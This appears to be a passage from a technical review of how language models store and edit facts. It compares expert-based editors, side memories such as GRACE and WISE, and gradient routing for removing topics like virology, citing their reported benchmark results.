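Later work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues on tracing, though not on every kind of localisation. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a behaviour is stored. They intervened on 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to make it more truthful. With a simple intervention, heads chosen for their link to truthfulness did much better than random ones. When they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, the random ones were often just as good. They also sampled 24 single heads, and intervening on any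 one of five of these was enough to match training across the whole model. This work concerns a general tendency rather than single facts, but it gives reason not to conclude from a successful edit that the edited part stored the behaviour.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they found it useful to target the layers that look up a fact, such as those where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's internal vectors. Training only these layers made edits hold up better when the question became multiple choice, made the old answers harder to bring back by retraining, and had fewer side effects than the alternatives. Tracing-based choices often did no better than training the entire model. The two studies measured different things, since Hase and colleagues mainly scored the edited prompt, where editing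 almost any layer works. Location may matter more for how well an edit holds up under other tests than for whether it works on the original prompt.

So in a mixture-of-experts model, knowing which expert handles a fact would not be enough to determine which expert to edit or whether the edit would be safe.

### Editing several experts at once

Gu and colleagues designed MoEEdit for models in which each expert has its own memory matrix Wₙ and its own key kₙ for the same token. With gₙ as the weight the router gives expert n, the layer's output is:

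v = Σₙ gₙWₙkₙ

Because the experts' weighted outputs are added together, how much one expert should change depends on what the others do. Suppose that for Berg the router gives expert A a weight of 0.6 and expert B a weight of 0.4, and that the combined output has to change by 1 in some direction. If only A changes, its own output must change by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. For another token with the same key in A but a router weight of 0.9, the combined output would then change by 1.5, which is more than the change for Berg.

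The second problem is routing shift. A router scores each expert by the dot product of its input u with a vector eₙ that represents the expert. If an edit in an earlier layer changes u by δu, the score of expert n changes by:

δsₙ = eₙ·δu

In a model that picks eight experts per token, suppose the eighth-ranked expert scores 1.00 and the ninth 0.98. If an edit shifts the gap by 0.03 in the ninth expert's favor, the two swap places. The token then passes through an expert that the editor never touched, and that expert's output changes the input to later routers. The router's weights stay the same, unlike in router drift.

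MoEEdit deals with this problem by giving each expert its own projector. The editor runs a large sample of text through the model, collects the keys that each expert produces, and finds the directions in which those keys are weak. It allows changes only along these directions, which keeps the expert's output and the input to every later router nearly the same for the sampled text.

The editor still has to divide the change among the experts. Solving for all of them at once requires inverting a matrix that grows with the number of experts, and in Gu and colleagues' test this became infeasible beyond about 60 experts. MoEEdit instead updates one expert at a time while holding the others fixed, and goes through the active experts repeatedly in random order. This procedure converges to the problem's single best solution.

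For one fact and a projected key of length 1, the best change for one expert is gr/(g² + λ), where g is the expert's router weight, r is the part of the required change that the other experts don't yet supply, and λ sets the penalty on large updates. Suppose the intended change is 1, the router weights are again 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and λ = 0.1. On the first pass, A changes by 1.30 and B by 0.33. Further passes reduce A's change and increase B's until they settle at 0.97 and 0.65, in proportion to their router weights. Together they produce 84% of the intended change, falling short because of the penalty.

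MoEEdit's solution spreads each fact over several experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it changes five layers, each with eight active experts per token, so editing a single fact can alter up to 40 experts. If routing were uniform, editing 1,000 facts would almost certainly alter every expert in those layers.

### One thousand edits

Gu and colleagues made 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in batches of 50. They compared MoEEdit with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, AdaLoRA (which trains low-rank adapters), and UnKE (an editor designed for free text).

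| Method | Layers changed | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before editing) | None | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 30 | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| AdaLoRA | All | 51.9% | 49.8% | 48.1% |
| UnKE | 7 | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% |
| MoEEdit | 3 to 7 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% |

MoEEdit was clearly the best on all three scores. With it, specificity fell by only 3.5 points after editing. If each fact had ten control prompts, as in the example that Gu and colleagues print, the model would prefer the wrong answer on about 350 more of the 10,000 prompts than before. Fine-tuning left specificity below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model now preferred the answer from the edit on most control prompts.

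On ZsRE questions unrelated to the edited facts, the model's accuracy was 40.9% before editing, 42.8% after MoEEdit and 2.2% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had evidently damaged the model far beyond the facts it was meant to change.

The comparison is less fair than it looks in the table. Gu and colleagues ran both kinds of fine-tuning without any penalty for changing the model's other predictions, and they didn't include a version of MEMIT or AlphaEdit adapted to experts. The methods also changed different layers, and the choice of layer mattered a lot in Hase and colleagues' experiments, so some of MoEEdit's advantage might come from editing layers 3 to 7 instead of layer 30.

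Results were weaker on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, of which the router selects four. Efficacy was 95.9% and specificity 81.1%, but the edits carried over to only 44.1% of paraphrases. Fine-tuning reached 58.4%, which Gu and colleagues call a slight lead. An edit that doesn't carry over to a rewording of its own question is also less likely to affect questions about other subjects, so the high specificity may partly reflect how narrow the edits were.

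The researchers measured routing shift by comparing the experts chosen for each token before and after editing. Routing similarity is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In a model that picks eight experts, replacing one lowers the similarity from 100% to 78%, because seven of nine are shared. The next table gives the similarity on 1,000 unedited COUNTERFACT examples. The researchers restricted fine-tuning to layer 7 for this test, so these figures come from different edited models than the specificity scores above.

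| Method | Layers 11–20 | Layers 21–30 | Layers 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 48.8% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| MoEEdit without projection | 73.6% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| MoEEdit | 87.0% | 88.6% | 90.2% |

After fine-tuning, a typical token kept between three and four of its eight experts, compared with about seven and a half after MoEEdit. The projection helped, but MoEEdit without it was still much more stable than fine-tuning, so something else, perhaps the penalty on large updates, must account for the rest of the difference.

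Even with the projection, similarity on these prompts stayed below 100%. The constraint holds only approximately, and only for the sampled text.

### A faster editor and a test without the projection

Gu and colleagues reported routing but not specificity for the version without projection. In *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) test specificity without projection for a related editor, MoTE.

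MoTE treats the experts' matrices in a layer as one three-dimensional block of numbers, whose dimensions are experts, inputs and outputs. Experts that trained together tend to vary in related ways. MoTE extracts the main patterns of variation from the original weights and builds every update from them, so it solves only for a small core of numbers that combines the patterns. An algebraic identity reduces the largest matrix it has to invert to about 50 by 50, with one row and column for each edit in a batch, however many experts there are. MoTE solves the problem once, at the last edited layer, and passes smaller versions of the solution to the layers before it.

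Once the target vectors were ready, 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B took 77 seconds with MoTE and 477 seconds with MoEEdit. MoEEdit scored higher than MoTE on efficacy (97.9% vs 97.0%), generalisation (86.5% vs 82.6%) and specificity (83.5% vs 79.6%). Maksimov and colleagues thus confirmed MoEEdit's high specificity, as well as its weakness on GPT-OSS-20B, where it got only 38.8% of paraphrases right.

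The group then switched off the projection in MoTE and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Efficacy with projection | Efficacy without | Specificity with projection | Specificity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97.0% | 49.6% | 79.6% | 48.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.6% | 50.1% | 81.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89.2% | 49.9% | 75.3% | 50.3% |

Without the projection, all three models chose between the old and new answers at about chance level. The edits also failed, so this looks like general damage to the models rather than successful edits with wider side effects. All three models still had their experts and routers, but these did not prevent the collapse.

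This doesn't prove that a projection is the only constraint that works. In MoTE's equations, only the projection and the penalty on large updates protect existing outputs, so removing the projection left only the penalty. In the dense model that Yang and colleagues studied, AlphaEdit also collapsed when that penalty was weak, but did well without a projection when it was strong. A heavier penalty might also let MoTE work without a projection, but neither group that edited MoE models reports trying this.

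MoTE's results also suggest caution in using routing similarity to measure side effects. On untouched prompts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, MoTE's routing similarity was between 66% and 70%, lower than MoEEdit's without projection, yet its specificity was nearly 80%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it changed routing more than MoEEdit did but had slightly higher specificity. Many of the swapped experts probably had low router weights and contributed little.

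Large changes in routing can still affect answers. In *RouteVerify*, Du, Rossi and Hu (2026) asked nine MoE models to judge steps in mathematical solutions and replaced their router scores with scores recorded on other solutions. Replacing the scores in every layer shifted the judgements of all nine models, and by more than random changes of the same size did. But only one model responded detectably differently to scores recorded on a correct step than to scores recorded on a wrong one. Changing the routes seems mostly to disturb an answer without supplying a particular new one. If this also holds for recalling facts, an edit that shifts routing is more likely to make unrelated answers unreliable than to replace them with the edited fact.

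### Tracing facts to experts

If each fact were stored in one expert, an editing method might need fewer safeguards. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) looked for such experts by adding noise to the subject of a prompt and then restoring the contributions of single experts. They chose a layer and an expert using half of 256 facts and tested the choice on the other half.

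In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about 51% of the recovery from restoring the whole layer. Inserting its contribution from a different fact didn't help, so the effect was specific to the fact. In Mixtral, which picks two of eight experts per layer, the best single candidate did worse than the other expert active on the same prompts. Only the pair chosen by the router did better than other pairs.

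Lu and colleagues considered only experts that the router had chosen for at least half of the facts in the first group. These experts are shared across many facts, so the Qwen3 result does not show that each fact has its own expert. Editing one of them to change Berg's employer would risk changing the employer recalled for other people who depend on the same expert, unless their keys inside it were very different from Berg's.

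These results also don't show that layers 3 to 7 are the wrong ones for MoEEdit to edit. Lu and colleagues restored activity at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, whereas locate-then-edit methods usually change what the model computes at the subject's name. The model could retrieve an employer in an early layer and use it in a late one. Restoring the expert also never made the true answer the model's first choice, so the expert is at most one part of a longer process.

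### Side effects that specificity misses

A specificity of 81% shows very little about how much of the model an edit has spared. On COUNTERFACT, if an edit changed the model's answer about OneDrive from Microsoft to Apple, the test would still be scored as correct as long as Microsoft remained more likely than Google. The control prompts are also close to the edited relation, so they can't reveal damage to arithmetic or grammar.

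The choice of control questions can greatly affect measured specificity. Yang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 edits to Olmo-3-7B, a dense model, using each of two datasets. Specificity was 72.8% on COUNTERFACT and 33.4% on Ripple, which Roi Cohen and colleagues built to study the ripple effects of edits.

Ripple effects are an edit's consequences for other facts, such as the industry Berg works in. If the model still gives the old answers about those facts, the edit has made its answers inconsistent. COUNTERFACT's specificity score can't detect this because its controls are about other subjects. A test that counted every changed answer as damage would be even worse, because it would give higher scores to editing methods that failed to update the related facts.

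Projection may have a similar drawback, because it does not distinguish old outputs that are still true from those that are not. If the protected sample contains text about the industry Berg works in, the constraint will help keep the outdated answer in place. Yang and colleagues used the Ripple data only for the usual three scores, and neither MoEEdit's nor MoTE's evaluation covers an edit's consequences.

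Edits can also erode a model's general ability long before a list of control prompts shows the damage. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original AlphaEdit experiments and continued to 10,000 edits. At 2,000 edits, their results matched the published ones, with 99% efficacy on Llama-3-8B. By 5,000, efficacy had fallen to 49%. Over the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, dropped from about 0.6 to about 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1.

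The model's score on a test of when to refuse also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits. The test mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound risky. A developer who only wanted to update facts about people's employers could therefore change how the model handles dangerous requests.

The number of edits at which the model breaks is uncertain. GPT-J's efficacy dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but returned to 98% at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this was a real recovery or a fault in the evaluation. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their scores were excellent. Replacing a faulty text-generation function fixed the problem for unedited models but not for edited ones. If the edits did cause the incoherence, all three standard scores did not reflect severe damage to the models.

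Other evaluations also found that many successive edits can damage a model's general abilities. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) followed AlphaEdit through 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model and found that the dominant directions of the edited weights gradually rotated away from their original positions as scores on a set of language tasks collapsed. Yang and colleagues saw noticeable drops in performance on coding and difficult science questions after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, while performance on both stayed stable with their own editor.

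Both evaluations of MoE editors stop at 1,000 edits and do not test coding, reasoning or refusals. MoEEdit's stable accuracy on the unrelated ZsRE questions is encouraging, but those are also short factual questions.

### Experts or constraints

MoEEdit had small side effects in the tests that Gu and colleagues ran, probably mainly because of its added constraints. Fine-tuning, AdaLoRA and UnKE did far more damage when editing the same kind of model, with the same experts. MoTE failed entirely without its projection. If separate experts were enough to contain an edit, these methods should have benefited from them too.

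Dense models, which have no experts, offer a further check. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiments, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered the specificity of Qwen2.5-3B from 84.0% to 80.0%, with an efficacy of 99.8%. That is close to MoEEdit's result on Qwen3-30B-A3B with half as many edits. The other dense models lost more specificity, from 8 points in GPT-J to 25 in Llama-3.2-1B, excluding two in which most of the edits failed. Across the two groups' experiments, MoEEdit lowered the specificity of the three MoE models by between 1 and 8 points. The experts might therefore help somewhat, perhaps because different subjects have more distinct keys inside them. But the models also differ in size, training and number of edits, any of which could explain the gap.

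Of the four conditions for low interference, the projection mainly affects feature overlap, which it reduces by steering each update away from keys that the expert already uses. This keeps the gates fairly stable. The projection doesn't reduce gate overlap, since Berg and Holm can still activate the same eight experts. The protection works within each compartment and would work much the same way if there were only one.

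A direct test would be to train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, make the same edits in both, and vary the strength of the constraint. If the MoE model kept more of its other answers at every strength, the difference would be due to the experts.

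## Experiments that write new knowledge into separate memory

Another way to edit a model is to store the new fact in separate parameters and leave the original weights unchanged. This is the closest artificial counterpart to placing a new memory on an unused dendritic branch. Freezing the old weights guarantees parameter locality. In the interference formula, the new parameters can change the answer about Jonas Holm only if their gate opens for a question about Holm. Behavioural locality therefore depends largely on the rule that determines when the model uses the new parameters.

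### A table with a million slots

A memory layer is a large table in which each row, or slot, holds a key and a value, both learned in training. The layer turns a token's vector into a query, finds the k keys that match it best, and converts their match scores into weights p that add up to 1. Its output, before a final scaling step, is the weighted sum of the values in those slots:

y = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₖvₖ

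In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 128 billion parameters in memory tables and saw the largest gains on factual tasks. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million slots. Four parallel lookups pick 32 slots each, so a token reads at most 128 slots, or about one in 8,000, whereas a mixture of experts that picks 8 of 128 experts uses one in 16.

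This model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, so the slots already held knowledge when training on the new facts began. Learning a new fact is therefore more like changing a few rarely used synapses than filling an empty dendritic branch.

### Choosing which slots to change

Sparse lookups did not prevent forgetting by themselves. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch of text had read, the model forgot more than when they trained a selection. Some slots probably help with grammar or other general tasks, and almost any text may read them. The group therefore ranked the slots with a formula that search engines use to find words typical of a document:

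score of slot i = (c / C) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

Here c is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, C is the total number of reads in the batch, B is the number of background batches of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and b is the number of those that read the slot at least once. If the new batch makes 10,000 reads, a slot that it reads 200 times and that 900 background batches also read scores 0.002. A slot that it reads only 50 times, but that only four background batches read, scores 0.026 and ranks much higher.

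Training then changes only the values in the top-ranked slots. In the terms used for simulated dendrites, the plasticity gate is narrower than the activity gate. A changed slot still affects every input that reads it, but the ranking favours slots that few other inputs read.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with each batch made up of rewordings of a single fact. Training 500 memory slots per batch was enough for sparse memory to match or beat full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters at learning the facts. The model's score on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions, dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with low-rank adapters and 11% with sparse memory. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 trainable slots per batch. All three methods led to about the same score on questions about the passages,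 and the model again forgot much less with sparse memory.

Each method used the optimiser that suited it best. Sparse memory used plain gradient descent, and the others used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum over from earlier steps. With plain gradient descent, the adapters that learned the new facts best lost only about a third of their Natural Questions score, but they scored 0.58 on the new facts, against more than 0.7 for sparse memory. Sparse memory still forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the optimiser explains only part of the difference in forgetting.

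The choice of background text also affects forgetting, which increased significantly when the group ranked slots against the trivia questions themselves instead of ordinary text. The method protects the knowledge represented in its background sample, as AlphaEdit does with its sampled keys.

Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the rewordings of its answer typically share 100 to 500 slots, which the model often reads at the edges of names. A question about the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* had 169 shared slots, and training 25 of them was enough for the model to answer correctly. A slot that responds to Anna Berg's name is a good place to store her new employer. But the ranking might also select a slot that responds to any employee of Norvik Shipping, because ordinary text rarely mentions the firm, and training that slot could change the model's answer about Jonas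 Holm. The group measured forgetting on broad benchmarks, which would not reveal such a change.

### Adding memory to a finished model

Most existing models have no memory layer. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers at three points in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with about half a billion parameters. They first trained the new layers on general assistant responses and then on 60,000 medical exam questions, changing at most 512 of the 16,384 slots per layer at each step.

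The table shows results for the version that ranks slots by how much more often the model reads them on the new batch than on background data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical questions | General trivia | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory in place of feed-forward layers | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
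| Memory beside feed-forward layers | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| The same, with a trainable memory strength | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| Low-rank adapters | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Replacing the old layers was a mistake because it threw away parameters that every input used. Adding memory beside the old layers caused very little forgetting, but the model also learned only about half as much medicine as it did with the other two methods, so some of the advantage may come from learning less. When the memory's strength was trainable, the model learned more and lost 3.3 points on trivia, though its perplexity did not rise. With Lin and colleagues' original ranking and a fixed memory strength, the model gained only 0.2 points on the medical questions.

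The number of changed parameters can't explain the lower forgetting. Each step changed about 1.4 million memory parameters, but the whole run could change 44 million, compared with 9 million for the adapters. If sparse updates helped, it was probably because the model read and changed different slots for different texts. Gupta and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of the first training stage.

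*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, compared the two ranking formulas. The original formula preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from one set of trivia questions, and the newer formula did so when it learned from another. These small-scale replications are useful, but they don't show how well the method works in a large finished model.

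### A codebook with a radius for each entry

GRACE stores corrections in memory that was empty before. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach a codebook to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model made the mistake, usually at the last token of the prompt. GRACE trains the value until the model produces the right answer.

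For every new prompt, the model finds the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before, and the answer is unchanged. A developer can also undo an edit completely by deleting its entry. Undoing an edit is much harder after thousands of changes to shared weights.

The radius has to include rewordings of the edited question and exclude everything else. No radius can do this if an unrelated prompt is closer to the key than a rewording is. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that this is common, because prompts that share words tend to have similar vectors. For example, if the edited prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the unrelated prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" is often closer to it than the rewording "Pittsburgh is a twin city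 of" is.

Suppose a developer corrects "Anna Berg works at" and gives the entry a radius of 1.5. The distances from Berg's key might be:

| Prompt | Distance | Answer with a radius of 1.5 | Answer with a radius of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg is employed by | 1.2 | Calder Hospital (right) | Calder Hospital (right) |
| Jonas Holm works at | 2.0 | Norvik Shipping (right) | Calder Hospital (wrong) |
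| The employer of Anna Berg is | 2.8 | Norvik Shipping (wrong) | Calder Hospital (right) |

The smaller radius misses a rewording, and the larger one gives Holm the wrong employer.

Later edits can partly undo this one, even though nobody retrains its stored value. Suppose Holm leaves Norvik for a food company, and the developer corrects that too. The two keys are 2.0 apart, so their regions would overlap if each had a radius of 1.5. Because the answers differ, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, 1.0. "Anna Berg is employed by", which is 1.2 from Berg's key, now falls outside its radius, and the model again answers "Norvik Shipping".

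If Holm had joined Calder Hospital instead, Holm's answer would match Berg's, and GRACE would enlarge Berg's radius to 3 rather than add an entry. That would correct Holm's answer and the missed rewording, but it could also wrongly change the answer for a third colleague, at a distance of 2.5, who still works at Norvik.

In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) saw the first of these problems in practice. As they added edits to Llama-2-7B, collisions made the radii shrink exponentially, until rewordings matched almost no entries. Starting with a radius of 500 instead of 1 did not help. GRACE had generalised better in Hartvigsen and colleagues' experiments on T5, a small model of an older type whose encoder reads the whole question before the model answers. The vector at the last token of a current language model may be a poor summary of what a question means.

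Codebooks also grow at very different rates. In Hartvigsen and colleagues' tests, 1,000 question-answering edits used only 137 keys because many had the same answer, while 1,392 corrections to made-up biographies used 1,341. Rizwan and colleagues counted 1,682 entries for 300 COUNTERFACT edits, since GRACE needed several rewordings of each fact to generalise. They also found that shrinking the radii removed some edits. To address these problems, they train a small network that moves rewordings closer to the edit and similar-looking prompts farther away. Training requires examples of both, and new prompts tended to be harder to separate than the training examples.

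### Side memories and added experts

WISE keeps all the edits together in a copy W′ of one feed-forward matrix W. Training changes only the copy. For an input x with activations a(x), the model computes a score:

s(x) = ‖(W′ − W) a(x)‖

The score is the size of the change that the edits would make to this layer's output. The model uses W′ if the score is above a threshold and W otherwise, so it ignores the edits wherever they would have only a small effect.

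The threshold is the lowest score of any edited prompt so far. During training, a penalty pushes the scores of sampled unrelated prompts below 5 and those of edited prompts above 20. After 1,000 edits, 100% of unrelated answers stayed the same with this penalty, compared with 72% without it.

Holm's key was 60% aligned with Berg's in the earlier example. If Berg's question scores 25 from that edit alone, Holm's scores 15. With a threshold of 20, the model uses the old matrix for Holm, so the answer doesn't change, which an ordinary edit couldn't achieve without a projection. However, a rewording about Berg that is 70% aligned scores only 17.5, so the model uses the old matrix for that too. If a later edit scores 14, the threshold falls to 14 for every prompt, and the model then uses the edited matrix for both the rewording and Holm's question. GRACE's radii tend to shrink as edits accumulate,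 whereas the WISE threshold can only fall.

The edits can also interfere with one another inside W′. WISE therefore divides them into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copy's weights, and merges the results. With five groups, the model got 64% of the edited prompts right when the subsets were completely separate and 73% when they partly overlapped. Another version keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest score. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right one only about 60% of the time. Training each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of earlier edits raised this to nearly 88%.

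Wang and Li (2024), in *LEMoE*, use experts as the separate memories. They first tested an ordinary MoE adapter, with four experts beside a frozen feed-forward layer, on 100 successive batches of ten edits. The adapter got nearly every batch right immediately after training on it, but at the end it got only about 60% of all the edits right, and almost none in some early batches. The router often sent an edited prompt to a different expert from the one that had learned the edit. The adapter therefore showed both kinds of damage seen in the studies of MoE forgetting, to the experts and to the routing.

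LEMoE adds a new expert for each batch of edits and freezes the earlier ones. To choose an expert, it averages the vectors of all the tokens in the prompt, transforms the average with a small network, and compares the result with a key for each expert. It then sends the whole prompt to the expert whose key matches best. Replacing this method with the ordinary router lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% on edited prompts and from 59% to 43% on rewordings of those prompts.

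LEMoE also groups similar edits into the same batch, making it easier to choose the right expert. Edits about Berg and Holm would probably share a new expert, which would then have to distinguish between them internally. The formula always selects an expert, even for a prompt unrelated to any edit, so the answer stays the same only if that expert does not change it. Wang and Li tested at most five experts and note that adding one for every batch would eventually take a lot of computing resources.

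| Method | Where new knowledge goes | What decides when the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Selected slots in a memory layer | How well a token's query matches each slot's key |
| GRACE | A codebook entry | Whether the prompt is within the nearest key's radius |
| WISE | A copy of one matrix | Whether the copy would change the layer's output by more than a threshold |
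| LEMoE | A new expert for each batch of edits | Which expert's key best matches the average vector of the prompt |

### Current comparisons

Newer tests confirm that GRACE rarely applies its stored edits to unrelated inputs, but usually fails to apply them to inputs they should cover. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) made 1,000 successive edits to several models, using the ZsRE question set. The last column shows the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same.

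| Model | Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRACE | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | WISE | 63% | 58% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 99% | 88% | 88% |
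| Qwen-2.5-7B | HoReN | 100% | 93% | 98% |

GRACE's perfect score in the last column means little, because a model that never used its codebook would get the same score. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern after 2,000 edits, and *PRISM Edit* (2026) found a clear gap between direct questions and rewordings for both GRACE and WISE. In Fang, Xie and Ran's test, WISE handled rewordings almost as well as the original prompts but lost more than a third of its edits. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its share of unchanged answers fell from 100% after 100 edits to 60% after 1,000. A threshold that had dropped too low would explain this, but the test didn't isolate the cause.

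HoReN keeps GRACE's frozen model and codebook but changes the reading rule. It averages the vectors of the last part of the prompt instead of using only the last token, and compares directions rather than distances. Before matching, it moves the query partway towards the stored keys it most resembles. Fang, Xie and Ran use only one step, because repeating it would eventually pull even unrelated prompts towards an entry. On Llama-3.1-8B, all three scores stayed above 89% through 50,000 edits, while AlphaEdit had collapsed by 10,000. This is strong evidence that the reading rule was the main weakness of the codebook approach, and that a better rule can work at scale.

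HoReN's ZsRE scores are weaker evidence about Berg and Holm. The unrelated questions in ZsRE share neither wording nor subject with the edits, so a reading rule can reject them easily. If Berg's entry is the only one in memory and Holm's question starts out closer to it than a reworded question about Berg does, moving both questions towards that entry's key leaves Holm's closer. HoReN's averaging may make the reworded question start out closer instead, but ZsRE doesn't test this. Fang, Xie and Ran also report gains on WikiBigEdit, a harder test whose control questions share subjects and relations with the edits.

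Even a rule that recognised every rewording of an edited question would not update the answers to related questions that should also change. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID does not update its answer about the pandemic before that.

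## Experiments that assign data to chosen parameters during training

Editors and side memories are applied to a trained model, whose knowledge is already spread over shared weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch can instead choose in advance which parameters will learn from which text. EMO's document pools encourage this kind of division without labels. Other methods use labels, such as "virology" or the title of a Wikipedia article, to assign text to parameters.

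Researchers have mostly tested these methods by removing knowledge from a model. If a model's knowledge of virology sits in a known set of parameters, setting those parameters to zero (ablation) should delete that knowledge and spare the rest. Researchers usually compare this approach with data filtering, which trains a new model on data without the topic's text, and post-hoc unlearning, which changes a finished model until it does badly on the topic.

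### A mask for each training example

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. The model makes each prediction as usual, using all its parts. During backpropagation, gradient routing multiplies the gradient at chosen points by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and values in between reduce it.

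In the terms used for simulated dendrites, the mask is a plasticity gate set by a label, while the activity gates stay open until someone switches the assigned parameters off. The method confines learning to chosen parameters without using a local learning rule.

In one experiment, the group trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the group had not routed there. This helps a developer who wants to capture a whole subject with a few labelled words, but it could be a problem for one who wants to change a fact about California without affecting Oregon.

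A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. So removing them initially damaged the whole model, probably because the other parameters had learned to rely on them.

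A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of this. Cloud and colleagues then retrained the model on two virology texts to see how easily the knowledge would return. After that, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Excluding the 20 routed words barely changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

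### How unlabelled examples reach the right place

Labels are never complete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the target text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer can either discard useful text or let some hazardous text through, and a model trained on the filtered data will learn from any hazardous text that remains.

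Gradient routing is less sensitive to missing labels. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from stories that mention forests, trees or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, routing followed by ablation removed more than filtering did, although the model also became worse at the other stories. They call the effect absorption and explain it in three steps:

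1. Labelled examples create features in the assigned part that are useful for the whole topic.
2. Those features also respond to unlabelled examples of the topic and improve the predictions.
3. Less error remains, so the other parameters have less reason to learn the same thing.

A small calculation shows why the assigned part must be active when the unlabelled examples arrive. Suppose the correct output for a forest story is 1, and the core of the model and an assigned module each contribute part of it, starting from 0. Both respond equally strongly to the story. Every forest story trains the module, but only the unlabelled ones also train the core. If a fraction q of the stories have labels, the core moves 1 − q times as far as the module, and its final share of the output is:

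core's share = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The core supplies a third of the output when half the stories are labelled, and about 9% when 90% are labelled. Its share would be even smaller if the module learned first and left little error for the core to reduce. A filtered model has no module, so its core learns the full output if there are enough unlabelled stories.

DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each kind of data, did not show absorption. Only one expert in each layer is active at a time, and unlabelled forest stories go through the general expert, which therefore learns them. Keeping an expert inactive protects it from labelled text of the wrong kind, but also prevents it from absorbing unlabelled text of the right kind.

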